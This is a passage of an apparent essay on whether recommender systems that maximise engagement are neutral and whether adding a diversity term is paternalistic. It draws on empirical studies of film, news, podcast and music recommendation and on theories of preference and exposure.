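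The defence answers one version of the objection, the charge of paternalism about ends described in the previous section. The system has no list of improving films, and it will show horror to someone who gets real enrichment from horror. But it does assume that users choose badly by their own standards, which is the negative judgement in Quong's definition. In one of the paper's examples, a student is putting off revising for an exam, and the best recommendation is a video dull enough to send the student back to their books. If the service doesn't explain what it is doing, it is managing how the student spends their time without their agreement, which many people would resent even if they passed the exam.

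The prediction that users would always choose this system also follows from an assumption, that the reflective self is the one making the choice. A real person on a sign-up page at the end of a long day might ask for the cat videos. (Whether a benefit has to be one that users would recognise themselves is a question for the debate about nudges.)

### Films for tonight and films for next week

One of the three researchers who wrote *Recommendation and Temptation* subscribed to Netflix when it still mailed DVDs. The researcher first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later.

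Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for this pattern in the records of Quickflix, an Australian DVD rental service. Customers kept an ordered queue of films they wanted to rent, had three discs at home at any time and paid no late fees. They added films to the queue to watch later, but could decide on the evening itself which disc to put on. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

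To measure how highbrow each film was, the researchers had 145 American volunteers score films both as "should" films, which mainly offer long-term benefits, and as "want" films, which mainly offer immediate pleasure. They subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score, worked out how features such as a film's genre and age predicted the difference, and used the result to score all 17,258 films in the catalogue. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning documentary from 1942, was at the "should" end, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film, was at the "want" end.

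Customers did keep "should" films longer, though the effect was small. A film one standard deviation closer to the "should" end of the scale stayed out 2 per cent longer. The average rental lasted 12 days, and the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Milkman and colleagues examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. When the first film was the more highbrow of the two, customers returned the second film before it in 13.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 11.3 per cent when the first film was the less highbrow.

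Customers may have had good reasons to keep serious films longer. They might have liked them more, but these films were less popular than others, and taking popularity into account made no real difference. They might also have sensibly kept a serious film on hand for the rare evening when it suited their mood. The main evidence against this is that customers delayed "should" films less as they gained experience of renting, which looks like people learning to correct a mistake. The researchers also asked 121 people who had returned films out of order why they did it. Nearly two thirds said that the "want" film was more appealing when the time came, but a large minority, 31 per cent, said that they were saving the other one for the right mood, which involves no weakness of will.

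Another limitation is that the ratings reflect the volunteers' views of what a film is good for, not the customer's. The scoring counts almost any documentary as something a customer ought to watch, even if that customer watches documentaries to relax.

Even so, the study challenges premise 1 in a way that a survey couldn't, because it compares two kinds of behaviour, queuing films and watching them. The two sometimes disagree, so "what people choose" can be ambiguous, and someone who trusts choices still has to decide which ones to trust. But the disagreement is slight. In almost nine pairs out of ten, customers returned the films in the order they had rented them, which is a fairly good record for revealed preference.

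Read et al. (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, found a much bigger gap in an experiment where people made real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films, either all at once for several occasions or one at a time. The 24 videos included *Schindler's List* on the highbrow side and *Four Weddings and a Funeral* on the lowbrow side. When picking a film for the same evening, 66 per cent of people chose a lowbrow one, compared with 37 per cent for the following week and 29 per cent for the week after that. Similarly, in a choice between lottery tickets, people who chose in advance were more willing to wait for a prize draw instead of finding out at once whether they had won.

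Choices made in advance aren't necessarily a better guide to what people really want than choices made in the moment. When people sit down to watch something, they know how their day went, which they didn't know when they planned. Someone who puts on a comedy after a bad day may really want it, and not just be too tired for what they had planned to watch. Read et al. end by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want, and they leave the question open.

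### Recommending what people wish they wanted

If people have two sets of preferences, a recommender could aim at either one and researchers could compare the results. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first showed 898 people 52 posts linking to articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both preferences for a new person from that person's reactions to 42 of the posts.

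In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to those 42 posts, and each was then recommended one of the remaining ten articles. The recommendation was either the article the models predicted they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or one picked at random. Participants said whether they wanted to read the recommended article or a random one, but everyone then had to read the recommended article and report on it, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from people who already liked the look of it.

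The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of recommendation differed. Of those offered what they actually wanted, 52 per cent chose to read it, against 40 per cent of those offered what they ideally wanted. The actual group also enjoyed the article more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But the ideal group felt better off for having read it (3.91 against 3.20) and felt more strongly that their time had been well spent (4.26 against 3.87). They also said they would pay more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again. The ideal recommendations were more often personal finance tips, and the actual ones were more often about a celebrity paternity scandal.

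This is the best evidence here that following clicks can leave people less satisfied on reflection, and it covers far more people than most studies of the subject. But it could mislead about music, because personal finance tips can make someone plainly better off and a song seldom does. Enjoyment is a large part of what most people want from a song, and people enjoyed the recommendations that drew more clicks more than the others. If the same pattern held for a listener choosing between a pop song and a folk song, they would not obviously be wrong to prefer the one they enjoyed more.

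The line between the two kinds of preference is also less clear than it seems. The models learned both from survey answers, so the experiment compared one survey question with another, although the answers about actual wants did predict more clicks. A person who has just said they would ideally read about pensions also has some reason to call an article about pensions time well spent.

Random articles did worse than either kind of recommendation on every measure. So departing from what people click on may help if it serves something else they care about, but doing so at random does not.

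Smitha Milli and colleagues got similar results to Khambatta and colleagues in a study of Twitter, now X. Milli's team compared political tweets ranked by predicted engagement with tweets ranked by what users said they wanted. According to Anwar and colleagues, users were more satisfied with the second ranking and felt fewer negative emotions. But Milli and colleagues warned that ranking by what users say they want might reinforce echo chambers, which would make the feed narrower.

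More recent work on what users say they want has mostly consisted of interviews and designs. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a clickable mock-up of TikTok with extra controls, including some for discovering varied content. The participants wanted more influence over what they saw. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which users expressed wishes for diversity that engagement signals don't pick up. These wishes may be sincere, but it is easy to tell an interviewer that you would like a broader feed, and the participants who tried the mock-up didn't have to watch what such a feed would recommend.

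### Planning for more variety than we enjoy

There is direct evidence that people overestimate how much variety they will want. In experiments published in 1990, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson had students choose snacks for a series of classes. Those who chose all their snacks in advance, a few weeks ahead, picked a wider mix than those who chose each snack on the day.

Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification bias*, put most of this extra variety down to two habits of mind. People mentally shrink the gaps between occasions, so they expect to tire of a favourite sooner than they will. They also treat choices offered together as a set, and a set looks better when it is balanced. Read and Loewenstein tested and rejected several explanations on which the extra variety would serve people well, such as reasonable caution about not knowing their future tastes.

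Rebecca Ratner, Barbara Kahn and Daniel Kahneman found something similar with music in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (1999). People choosing songs to hear one after another often switched to songs they liked less, and enjoyed them less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. They made these choices as they listened, rather than forecasting weeks ahead.

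Here, as in the film studies, people plan for more range than they later choose. Milkman and colleagues attribute this to weakness of will, so they treat the plan as right and the later choice as a lapse. Read and Loewenstein attribute it to a bad forecast, so they treat the later choice as right and the plan as the mistake. *Mixing virtue and vice* found both effects in the same experiments, since people who chose in advance picked more highbrow films and also a more mixed set. The gap between a user's plans and their plays doesn't, by itself, show which explanation applies. Weakness of will would favour recommending the neglected documentary, while a bad forecast would favour disregarding the plan and playing the favourite again.

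When someone asks a music service for more variety in general, the request is also weaker evidence than it seems of what they will enjoy. They are choosing for many future occasions at once, and people ask for too much variety when they choose this way. They are still entitled to ask, and a service that complies has their consent.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

The argument so far has assumed that people have underlying preferences that a recommender could infer from their clicks. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this assumption is unjustified. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they criticise behavioural economists for often picturing a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychology. On this view, the economist's job is to remove the errors and serve the preferences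 that remain.

Someone in a cafeteria might take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden ask what would happen if this person had perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. The person might still want the cake more when it was in front of them, without making a mistake, because better reasoning can correct false beliefs and bad arithmetic but needn't settle how much someone likes cake. This differs from the usual account, in which the person really prefers one of the two and the display distorts the choice.

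This challenges the definition of considered preference. A person given information, options and self-control may still prefer different things depending on how the service lays out the page. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have chosen to treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's actual preferences. Anwar and colleagues don't specify what enrichment consists of, which makes their model flexible but means that somebody still has to decide what counts.

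The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the desires people have from the desires they want to have, and thought that people are most themselves when they act on the desires they endorse. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) argues that recommenders frustrate these second-order desires by relying on uninformative signals. Brown also accepts that people form some preferences only when someone asks about them. In one of Brown's examples, a lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents becomes frustrated with it only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself doing this. On reflection, she comes to want to be a painter.

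Brown still thinks some preferences would suit the lawyer better than others. The lawyer has to find out which surroundings suit her and what kinds of challenge she enjoys, and a preference that ignores these facts will probably not make her happy. The same seems true of music. Even if there is no settled answer to whether someone prefers folk to pop overall, there can be one to whether a slow ballad will annoy them while they're running.

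If Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right, their argument also weakens the critic's case. A relevance score records what people picked from pages that a service had arranged, so the critic has no more reason to treat it as the listener's true preference than to treat a survey answer that way. Premise 1 can still be defended, but only as a claim about evidence. What people play is good evidence of what they want to play in similar circumstances, and other evidence can outweigh it.

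### From an unreliable click to a folk song

In the five-song example, C had a relevance of 0.80 and D had 0.60. If the critics of engagement are right and C's score owes a good deal to habit and a catchy chorus, the service should lower it. That alone doesn't justify playing D, whose score comes from the same sort of data and may be just as inflated. If the service has overestimated all five songs by the same amount, the best list is still A, B, C. D deserves C's place only if the error in C's score is more than 0.20 larger than the error in D's. Even then, the listener might be better served by a different pop song or by turning the music off.

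A diversity term doesn't depend on any of this. It moves D up because folk is far from pop, and would do the same for a listener whose plays matched their considered preferences exactly. To defend the swap as serving what the listener really wants, a service needs evidence that this particular listener would want folk. Some behaviour does provide it. If a person saves folk albums every month but never gets round to them, or rates the few folk songs they've heard more highly than the pop they play every day, the service has a reason to play them some folk. A year of playing the same pop playlist every evening gives it no such reason, because even if the listener is in a rut, nothing in those plays suggests that they would prefer folk.

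## Is a recommender that maximises engagement neutral?

In the second premise, the critic assumes that the all-pop list is a neutral starting point. If that list also steers people, a service that swaps in a folk song just replaces one influence with another, and the critic has to explain why only one of them is objectionable.

### Some food has to come first

The standard argument that nobody can avoid steering comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), they imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She has to put the food in some order, and she could choose one that makes customers as well off as possible, choose one at random, or maliciously choose one that makes them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein agree that the first option is paternalistic,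 but doubt that anyone would argue for the other two. Thaler said in a 2008 talk, also called *Libertarian Paternalism*, that "it's impossible not to meddle."

A real manager has more options than these, and most have a counterpart in a recommender:

| What the manager puts first | What a recommender would do |
|---|---|
| Food that will do customers the most good | Rank by estimated benefit, or add a diversity term for the listener's sake |
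| Anything, at random | Shuffle the catalogue |
| What most customers buy | Show everyone the chart |
| What each customer would have picked anyway | Rank by relevance score |
| Whatever brings in the most money | Rank by the effect on listening time and subscriptions |
| Whatever suppliers pay to promote | Sell places in the list |

Ranking by relevance and maximising engagement can lead to different recommendations. Suppose a listener has a 90% chance of playing a favourite song if it is on the page, and an 80% chance of searching for it and playing it if it isn't. They would never think of a second song, but would have a 50% chance of playing it if they saw it. If the page has room for one song, a relevance ranking picks the favourite, because the listener is more likely to play it. A service that wants as much listening as possible picks the second song, because showing it adds an average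 of 0.5 plays, while showing the favourite adds 0.1. The service drops the favourite even though it isn't trying to broaden the listener's taste.

A recommender that optimises for relevance has the better claim to neutrality, since it is meant to show people what they would have picked anyway. Thaler and Sunstein object that this can be circular, because choices that depend on how the options are arranged can't determine how to arrange them. They accept that most people will sometimes make the same choice whatever the arrangement, and in those cases following the majority works.

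Shuffling the catalogue doesn't avoid the problem, because a shuffle favours whatever the catalogue has most of. If 60 per cent of the tracks are pop, the average list will be 60 per cent pop. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated what several of these rules would do on Netflix, using a model of how two million American users chose among about 7,000 titles. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16 per cent, recommending the most popular titles to everyone would cut it by 12 per cent, and returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would cut it by 4 per cent. Random recommendations would barely increase the variety of what people watched, while the popularity list and the older algorithm would reduce it a lot. These figures are predictions, although the model did well at predicting how viewers in a separate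 experiment switched between kinds of title. The model measures what recommendations are worth to Netflix, and Zielnicki and colleagues avoid precise claims about what they are worth to viewers. But in the model each rule leads to different viewing, including random recommendation, which ignores viewers' tastes.

Jesse and Jannach's *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) connects this to research on nudges. Recommenders use the same mechanisms as nudges when they select and order items, whatever the operator intends. A service would still influence its users if it deleted its ranking code. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content*, the choice of catalogue, the labels on items and the design of the interface often explain a system's behaviour better than the algorithm alone.

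### What a recommendation adds to a choice

A critic could accept that some song has to come first but reply that the order hardly matters to adults who know what they like. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) tested how much it matters on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site ranked as the best matches and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films only from the first group. The researchers picked films from the second group and asked users in surveys how good they expected them to be, which brought the films to mind without recommending them. They left the third group alone.

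Over six months, users watched about 1.2 per cent of the films left alone, 1.4 per cent of those that appeared only in surveys, and 3.0 per cent of those the site could recommend. Making people think of a film therefore had a small effect, and recommending it had a much larger one. Recommendations also led people to read about the films, which survey questions did not. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction, so they were treating it as information about whether they would like the film.

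This counts against the idea that a ranking only reflects preferences people already have, because the ranking helps create the expectation that leads to the choice. It is also a problem for hidden diversity terms. If listeners read a high place as a prediction that a song will suit them, putting D above B misleads them about which song the service predicts will suit them better. A pure relevance ranking has the small advantage of not misleading them in this way.

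The experiment may understate the effect of position, since a survey question is a much weaker prompt than a large picture at the top of a screen. In Zielnicki and colleagues' model of Netflix, recommending a title to an average viewer triples the chance that they will watch it. Yet that average effect accounts for only 7 per cent of the gap in viewing between people who are recommended a title and average users who aren't. Just over half of the gap comes from tastes the first group already had, and 42 per cent from recommendations having more effect on people they suit. Steering works much better when it follows someone's tastes, so a company that wants engagement has a good reason not to steer against them.

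### Does maximising engagement narrow what people choose?

The best-known experiment on this took place on Spotify in April and May 2019. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them had a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home page. For about half, a model picked ten podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. Both versions were designed solely to increase podcast listening.

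Over two weeks, personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 29 per cent, entirely by getting more people to try podcasts. Holtz and colleagues measured variety by how evenly each person spread their streams over 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who would have played a podcast under either system, variety was 11 per cent lower with personalised recommendations. Differences between listeners in what they played grew by 6 per cent.

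The result depends on whether the average includes people who played nothing. If they are included, with their variety counted as zero, personalisation increased variety by 21 per cent, because it led more people to play something. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, so two weeks of personalised rows did not give listeners lasting new habits.

More recent evidence from Netflix suggests the opposite. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, all of whom worked at Netflix, analysed an experiment on 8.6 million subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the original recommender, while the other received every improvement that Netflix released over 60 days. None of the improvements was meant to promote less popular titles. People with the updated recommender watched for 0.37 per cent longer and played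 1.2 per cent more distinct titles. An index of how concentrated viewing was on a few titles fell by 1.2 per cent. Viewing moved from the hits (the most-played 5 per cent of titles) to moderately popular titles, while the least-played half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues explain this by the amount of data each title generates. A recommender that can't predict whether someone would like a lesser-known film recommends a hit instead. As it gets better at learning from limited data, it can match more of the moderately popular titles to the right viewers, but very obscure ones still generate too little data. So better predictions can have some of the same effect as a diversity term, though not for niche works.

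This is compatible with the Spotify result. Holtz and colleagues compared personalised recommendations with a chart and counted categories, whereas the Netflix experiment compared a recommender with a slightly older version and counted titles. Someone could watch more titles than before, all of them crime dramas.

Streaming as a whole may broaden people's range. Coavoux and Aussant (2025), in *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, used a French survey from 2018 to compare people who used streaming platforms with similar people who didn't. They estimate that streaming increases the variety of what people consume in music, films and television, with by far the largest effect in television. They take this as evidence against filter bubbles, the idea that personalisation shuts people in with what they already like. (It also widened the social gap in cultural range.)

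Matching similar people can't rule out that curious people are more inclined to sign up for streaming, and variety here is measured by the genres people report, not by what they played. The comparison also covers the whole service, not just its ranking. Coavoux and Aussant suggest that technology may matter mainly through its effect on cultural markets, and less through people's experience of culture. A service could widen people's range by offering thousands of foreign series while narrowing it by putting the same sort of series at the top of the page every night.

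People did not choose freely before recommenders existed either. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared listeners' streaming histories with the playlists of popular French radio stations. The stations usually repeated songs more than listeners did, but often played more songs by less popular artists. The study also found that recommendations from algorithms and from human editors can have opposite effects on the variety of someone's listening, depending on the type of listener.

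Experiments rarely last long enough to show the long-term effects of the feedback loop between rankings and plays. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of this loop, using real shopping records from Amazon and music-listening records from Last.fm. They tested eight standard recommenders, retraining each one every month. Each time a simulated user picked an item, they chose from the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability. Otherwise, they chose from a pool of 40 per cent popular items, 40 per cent their own past favourites and 20 per cent items new to them.

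At the end of the two years, simulated Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations spread their plays more evenly over the artists they listened to. But over the course of each run, users' plays became less even. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop steadily reduces individual variety, and that the benefit of relying on recommendations is illusory.

Variety fell even when the simulated users never took a recommendation, so their simulated habits are a likelier cause than the recommender. Four fifths of what they choose from is either popular or an old favourite. The measure of variety is also odd, because someone who plays two artists equally often scores as more varied than someone who plays fifty and has a clear favourite.

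The simulation gives stronger evidence for another claim, that the choice of recommender affects which works find an audience. All eight recommenders ranked items by predicted relevance, yet they directed demand to different items. On the Amazon data, one concentrated purchases almost entirely on the top sellers. Another, which recommends items similar to past purchases, also increased sales of mid-ranked and niche products. An operator who decides to "just rank by relevance" still has to choose among methods with different effects on sales.

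*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes the evidence on whether recommenders reinforce existing preferences as mixed and inconclusive, which seems fair. Some of the disagreement arises because some studies compare personalised lists with charts, others compare new algorithms with old ones, and others compare streaming with no streaming. None compares an engagement ranking with a situation where nothing influences the listener, because no such situation exists.

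### Built to captivate

Anthony Cross, in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, makes a more serious charge than a lack of neutrality. Cross argues that relying too much on recommenders can leave people with less aesthetic autonomy, less exploration and less satisfaction from art, mainly because the most popular systems are designed to captivate. Both the things they recommend and the ways they encourage people to engage with them are attractive at first and take no effort. According to Cross, this gradually reshapes people's aesthetic personalities in ways that tie them to the platform. For example, a listener who used to choose an album and sit through it might now open the app and let it run.

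If Cross is right, an engagement ranking does what critics accuse the diversity term of doing, because it changes people's relationship with music without asking them, and for the company's benefit. The Spotify effects faded quickly, which is mild evidence that such changes don't last, but two weeks of podcasts can't show what ten years of autoplay would do. *Contingent Discoverability* (2026), based on a survey of 1,501 people, disputes the assumption that algorithms largely override users' autonomy on streaming services, and distinguishes browsing from searching as ways of finding something to watch. People who mostly search don't rely on recommendations in the way that worries Cross, so the charge is most plausible for people who rarely search.

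Captivating people is also a fairly recent goal for recommenders. *Book Review* (2024), a discussion of Nick Seaver's *Computing Taste*, recounts how they began as a way to help people cope with too much information. Entrants in the Netflix Prize, a competition that started in 2006, had to predict what viewers would enjoy, and Netflix never used the winning entry. Companies later judged their systems by engagement and retention, and Seaver compares these systems to traps that "hook" users. The companies could have kept the older goal, so they chose engagement.

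### Does unavoidable influence excuse every influence?

Thaler and Sunstein extend the cafeteria argument to employers, who can enrol new staff in a retirement savings plan automatically or wait for them to apply. In one study, automatic enrolment raised initial participation from 49 to 86 per cent. Since both policies affect what employees do, Thaler and Sunstein say that neither is more objectionable as meddling than the other. By the same reasoning, adding a diversity term to a recommender would be no more objectionable as meddling than ranking by engagement.

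A malicious cafeteria director and a benevolent one both affect what people eat, but hardly anyone would call them equally objectionable. If all the options involve influence, influence alone can't make any of them wrong. People can still object to the influence's aim, method or strength.

Thaler and Sunstein also use the word "paternalism" in two ways. They define a policy as paternalistic if it aims to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off. Later they write that "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices, is often unavoidable". But their definition, like Dworkin's, depends on motive, so affecting choices isn't enough to make a policy paternalistic. A critic can therefore accept that influence is inevitable and still object to paternalism, because an operator can avoid it by ranking songs for some reason other than making listeners better off.

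This rescues the objection, but the objection then applies to an operator who wants listeners to get more out of music and not to one who wants to keep them in the app longer. Most people who dislike being managed for their own good would presumably also dislike being managed for a company's revenue.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, argue that it matters whether anyone is shaping a choice on purpose. They write that even if people would have chosen just as badly when left alone, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". A record shop that shelves albums alphabetically probably sells more of the bands near the door without anyone intending it, whereas a service that inserts folk songs to broaden people's tastes is trying to change what they play.

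But so is a service that adjusts its home page until people listen for longer. Hausman and Welch's distinction groups the two services together and separates them from the record shop. It does favour relevance ranking that aims only to help people find what they came for, much as a librarian might keep the most requested books near the desk. Schmidt, in *Power to Nudge*, discusses a related worry, that governments which nudge hold a power that citizens can't easily control. Listeners have little control over a company's ranking either, whether or not it includes a diversity term.

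### Whose acts move the list?

The critic's best remaining argument is that relevance responds to what the listener plays in a way that the credit for diversity does not. If someone stops playing C, its relevance falls and it eventually drops off the page, without anyone at the company having an opinion about it. The extra credit that D gets for being folk depends on the distance between folk and pop and on λ, the weight on diversity, and playing more pop won't change either of them.

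It's possible to put a number on this. With λ at 0.3, a second pop track can beat a folk track only if its relevance is higher by more than

(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.9 − 0.1) ≈ 0.34

where 0.9 and 0.1 are the distances between tracks of different genres and of the same genre. If the gap is larger than that, the listener's own behaviour decides which song they see. If it is smaller, the operator's goal decides. With λ at 0.1, the margin shrinks to 0.09, so a light diversity term overrules the listener only in close contests.

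This difference is real even if the engagement ranking isn't neutral. But listeners influence that ranking only through rules the company writes. The 2025 Netflix experiment, among other changes, gave new weights to plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings in the data used to train the recommender. Netflix uses these signals as stand-ins for whether members will keep subscribing. A viewer can finish a series and give it a thumbs-down, and Netflix decides which counts for more. Viewers supply the evidence, but they didn't choose retention as the goal, just as listeners didn't choose variety.

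A diversity term can also respond to the user, for example if a service raises λ for people who play the unfamiliar songs it offers and lowers it for people who skip them. The service might do this to make money. Holtz and colleagues cite research on Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. This is only a correlation, but a company that believed it was causal could add variety for the same commercial reason that another company removes it.

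A critic can therefore no longer object that the folk song disturbs a neutral list, but can still object that a fixed diversity term disregards more of the listener's past behaviour than a relevance ranking would, and ask the operator to justify the difference. An operator who maximises engagement also has to justify the third pop song. Pointing out that people play it isn't enough, because someone at the company decided that plays were what mattered.

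## If exposure changes taste, whose taste should count?

Someone who hears folk every week may come to love it or get sick of it. The folk track D's relevance of 0.60 in the five-song example therefore depends partly on what services have already played the listener, and playing D tonight changes what it will score next month. The argument so far has treated that score as a fixed fact about the listener that a service either follows or overrides. The critic's fifth premise, that adults' tastes are theirs to govern, is hard to apply if every list a service could show would leave the listener with slightly different tastes.

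### How familiarity changes liking

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc published experiments in which people rated nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces. They had seen some of these up to 25 times and others rarely or never, and they gave higher ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Zajonc called this the mere-exposure effect, because seeing something repeatedly was enough to make people like it, without any reward or argument.

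In the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of addiction, using something adds to a stock of "consumption capital", which makes using it again more attractive. For example, someone who has heard a hundred jazz records may get more out of the next one than a beginner would. The marketing researcher Samsun Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, objects that this account wrongly assumes more familiarity is always better, since people can tire of a favourite song when they hear it too often.

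Another psychologist, Daniel Berlyne, argued that people get little pleasure from something very strange, more as it becomes familiar, and less again once they know it so well that it bores them. Plotted against familiarity, pleasure forms an inverted U. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) cite some studies that support Berlyne and others that contradict him, though they say researchers now generally accept that familiarity matters a great deal to musical taste.

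If exposure always raised liking, a service could make almost any song popular by playing it enough, and we could learn nothing about a song from the fact that people came to like it. The psychologist James Cutting found some support for this in 2003. He briefly showed undergraduates Impressionist paintings, with little-known works appearing four times as often as famous ones. Afterwards, these students preferred the little-known works more often than students who hadn't seen the paintings did. Cutting concluded that exposure explains a great deal about which works become canonical.

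*How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that suggests otherwise. The researchers repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". People liked the Kinkades less after seeing them more, but this didn't happen with the Millais paintings. (Matthew Kieran, one of the four researchers, goes further in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, saying that people came to like the Millais paintings more.) Meskin and colleagues infer that the effect of exposure depends on quality.

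The experiment used only two painters, and Berlyne's curve could also explain its result. If Kinkade's pictures are simpler, people may reach the top of the curve and get bored sooner, in which case the experiment measured simplicity, not badness. Meskin and colleagues also suggest using exposure as a rough test of whether art is bad. When they were choosing pictures for a follow-up, they considered the painter Armen Eloyan as an example of bad art, but dropped Eloyan because the paintings grew on them. If researchers discard any bad painting that people start to like, they can't find out whether exposure makes people like bad paintings.

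### Four weeks of electronic music

Porcaro and colleagues tested exposure in conditions closer to those of a streaming service. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 from Italy, Spain and Portugal who used Spotify but didn't often listen to electronic music. The participants listened as usual for four weeks, then heard a three-minute mix of little-known electronic tracks every weekday for four weeks. They rated each mix and could then explore a playlist of the full tracks, but they weren't paid for the extra time. Four more weeks without recommendations followed.

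Half the participants heard a different electronic genre at each of the 20 sessions, and the other half heard only trance, an energetic dance style. To measure openness, the researchers asked whether participants would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day, and scored the answers from 0 to 5.

Openness rose slightly by the end of the listening sessions. A month later, it no longer differed significantly from its starting level, and it had changed no more in the varied group than in the trance group. A separate test timed how quickly people sorted electronic genres together with pleasant or unpleasant words. Their associations had been very slightly positive and moved closer to neutral. Every participant heard electronic music, so without a comparison group, the researchers could not tell whether the music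 caused even the small rise in openness.

The participants had little room to become more open, since their median score at the start was already 4, meaning they were willing to listen twice a week. Still, the study only weakly supports the hope that a month of unfamiliar music will change what people like.

The varied sessions aroused more curiosity than the trance sessions. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened the full playlist, compared with 9 in the trance group, although the varied group seemed to like the sessions slightly less. At the start, 79 per cent of the varied group rejected the idea that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments, but by the end only about half did. They also came to see electronic music as more varied than the trance group did. They seem to have learned more about the genre without coming to like it much more.

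In the final survey, participants remembered being lukewarm about electronic music before the study and said they had become more open since. This doesn't fit well with the scores they gave at the time. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people looking back may exaggerate how much their taste has changed.

### Short tests and self-confirming predictions

Four weeks may be too short. Knight's 2026 model starts from the mismatch between tastes, which develop over years, and services' tests, which generally last weeks or months. (The YouTube Music tests described earlier ran for two weeks.) In the model, a listener's enjoyment of a style rises with exposure and then falls. A curator, either an algorithm or a person, decides what to offer, trying to maximise engagement.

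Engagement is hard to interpret because it reflects both quality and familiarity. A listener may keep playing something because it is very good or because they have heard enough similar music to know how to listen to it, and they may skip something because it is bad or because they haven't heard enough of it yet.

One kind of curator in the model understands all this but looks only a short way ahead. It offers too little of an unfamiliar style because the style lowers engagement at first, and the gains that make up for this come after the curator has stopped counting. Another kind sees low engagement, concludes that the style is bad, and stops offering it, so the listener never hears enough of it to prove the curator wrong. Knight calls the result a self-confirming equilibrium, meaning that the curator's predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way. Dolan (2026) explains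 in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that the curator may also alternate between two poor choices. It plays something good until the listener is sick of it, and something worse just often enough to confirm that it is worse. It never learns that the listener would enjoy the good thing again after a break.

A curator that makes more mistakes can therefore be better for listeners. Its errors give listeners a break from overplayed music and give unfamiliar music some of the hearings it needs. Too many errors do harm because the curator loses useful information about what people like. Knight finds that welfare follows its own inverted U, rising and then falling as the predictions get noisier.

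Knight supports this with proofs and 1,000 simulated trials but no human participants, so how far it applies to real listeners depends on whether their tastes follow the assumed curve. Knight's main illustration is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took two decades to become the best-selling genre in the United States. Knight suggests that if an algorithm had tested hip-hop on disco and funk fans in 1978, low engagement would have ended it. But some people loved hip-hop immediately, and a personalised recommender might have found them. Hip-hop also spread without much help from radio, so it might have spread without an algorithm's help too.

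In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2025), Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath make the simpler assumption that tastes drift towards whatever the service recommends. They find that a recommender that sticks mostly to what already works can polarise people's preferences. This is another reason to think exploration affects tastes, but it doesn't show whether anyone is worse off, since people in this model come to prefer what they get.

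Knight's argument also supports giving listeners the repeated hearings they need of the same unfamiliar style, rather than variety in general. A service that offers folk on Monday, bossa nova on Tuesday and drone on Wednesday might never get a listener past the first awkward hearing. A diversity term that rewards music for differing from what the listener has played before has this fault, because each folk song they play makes folk less different and reduces its bonus.

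### Six plays of two styles

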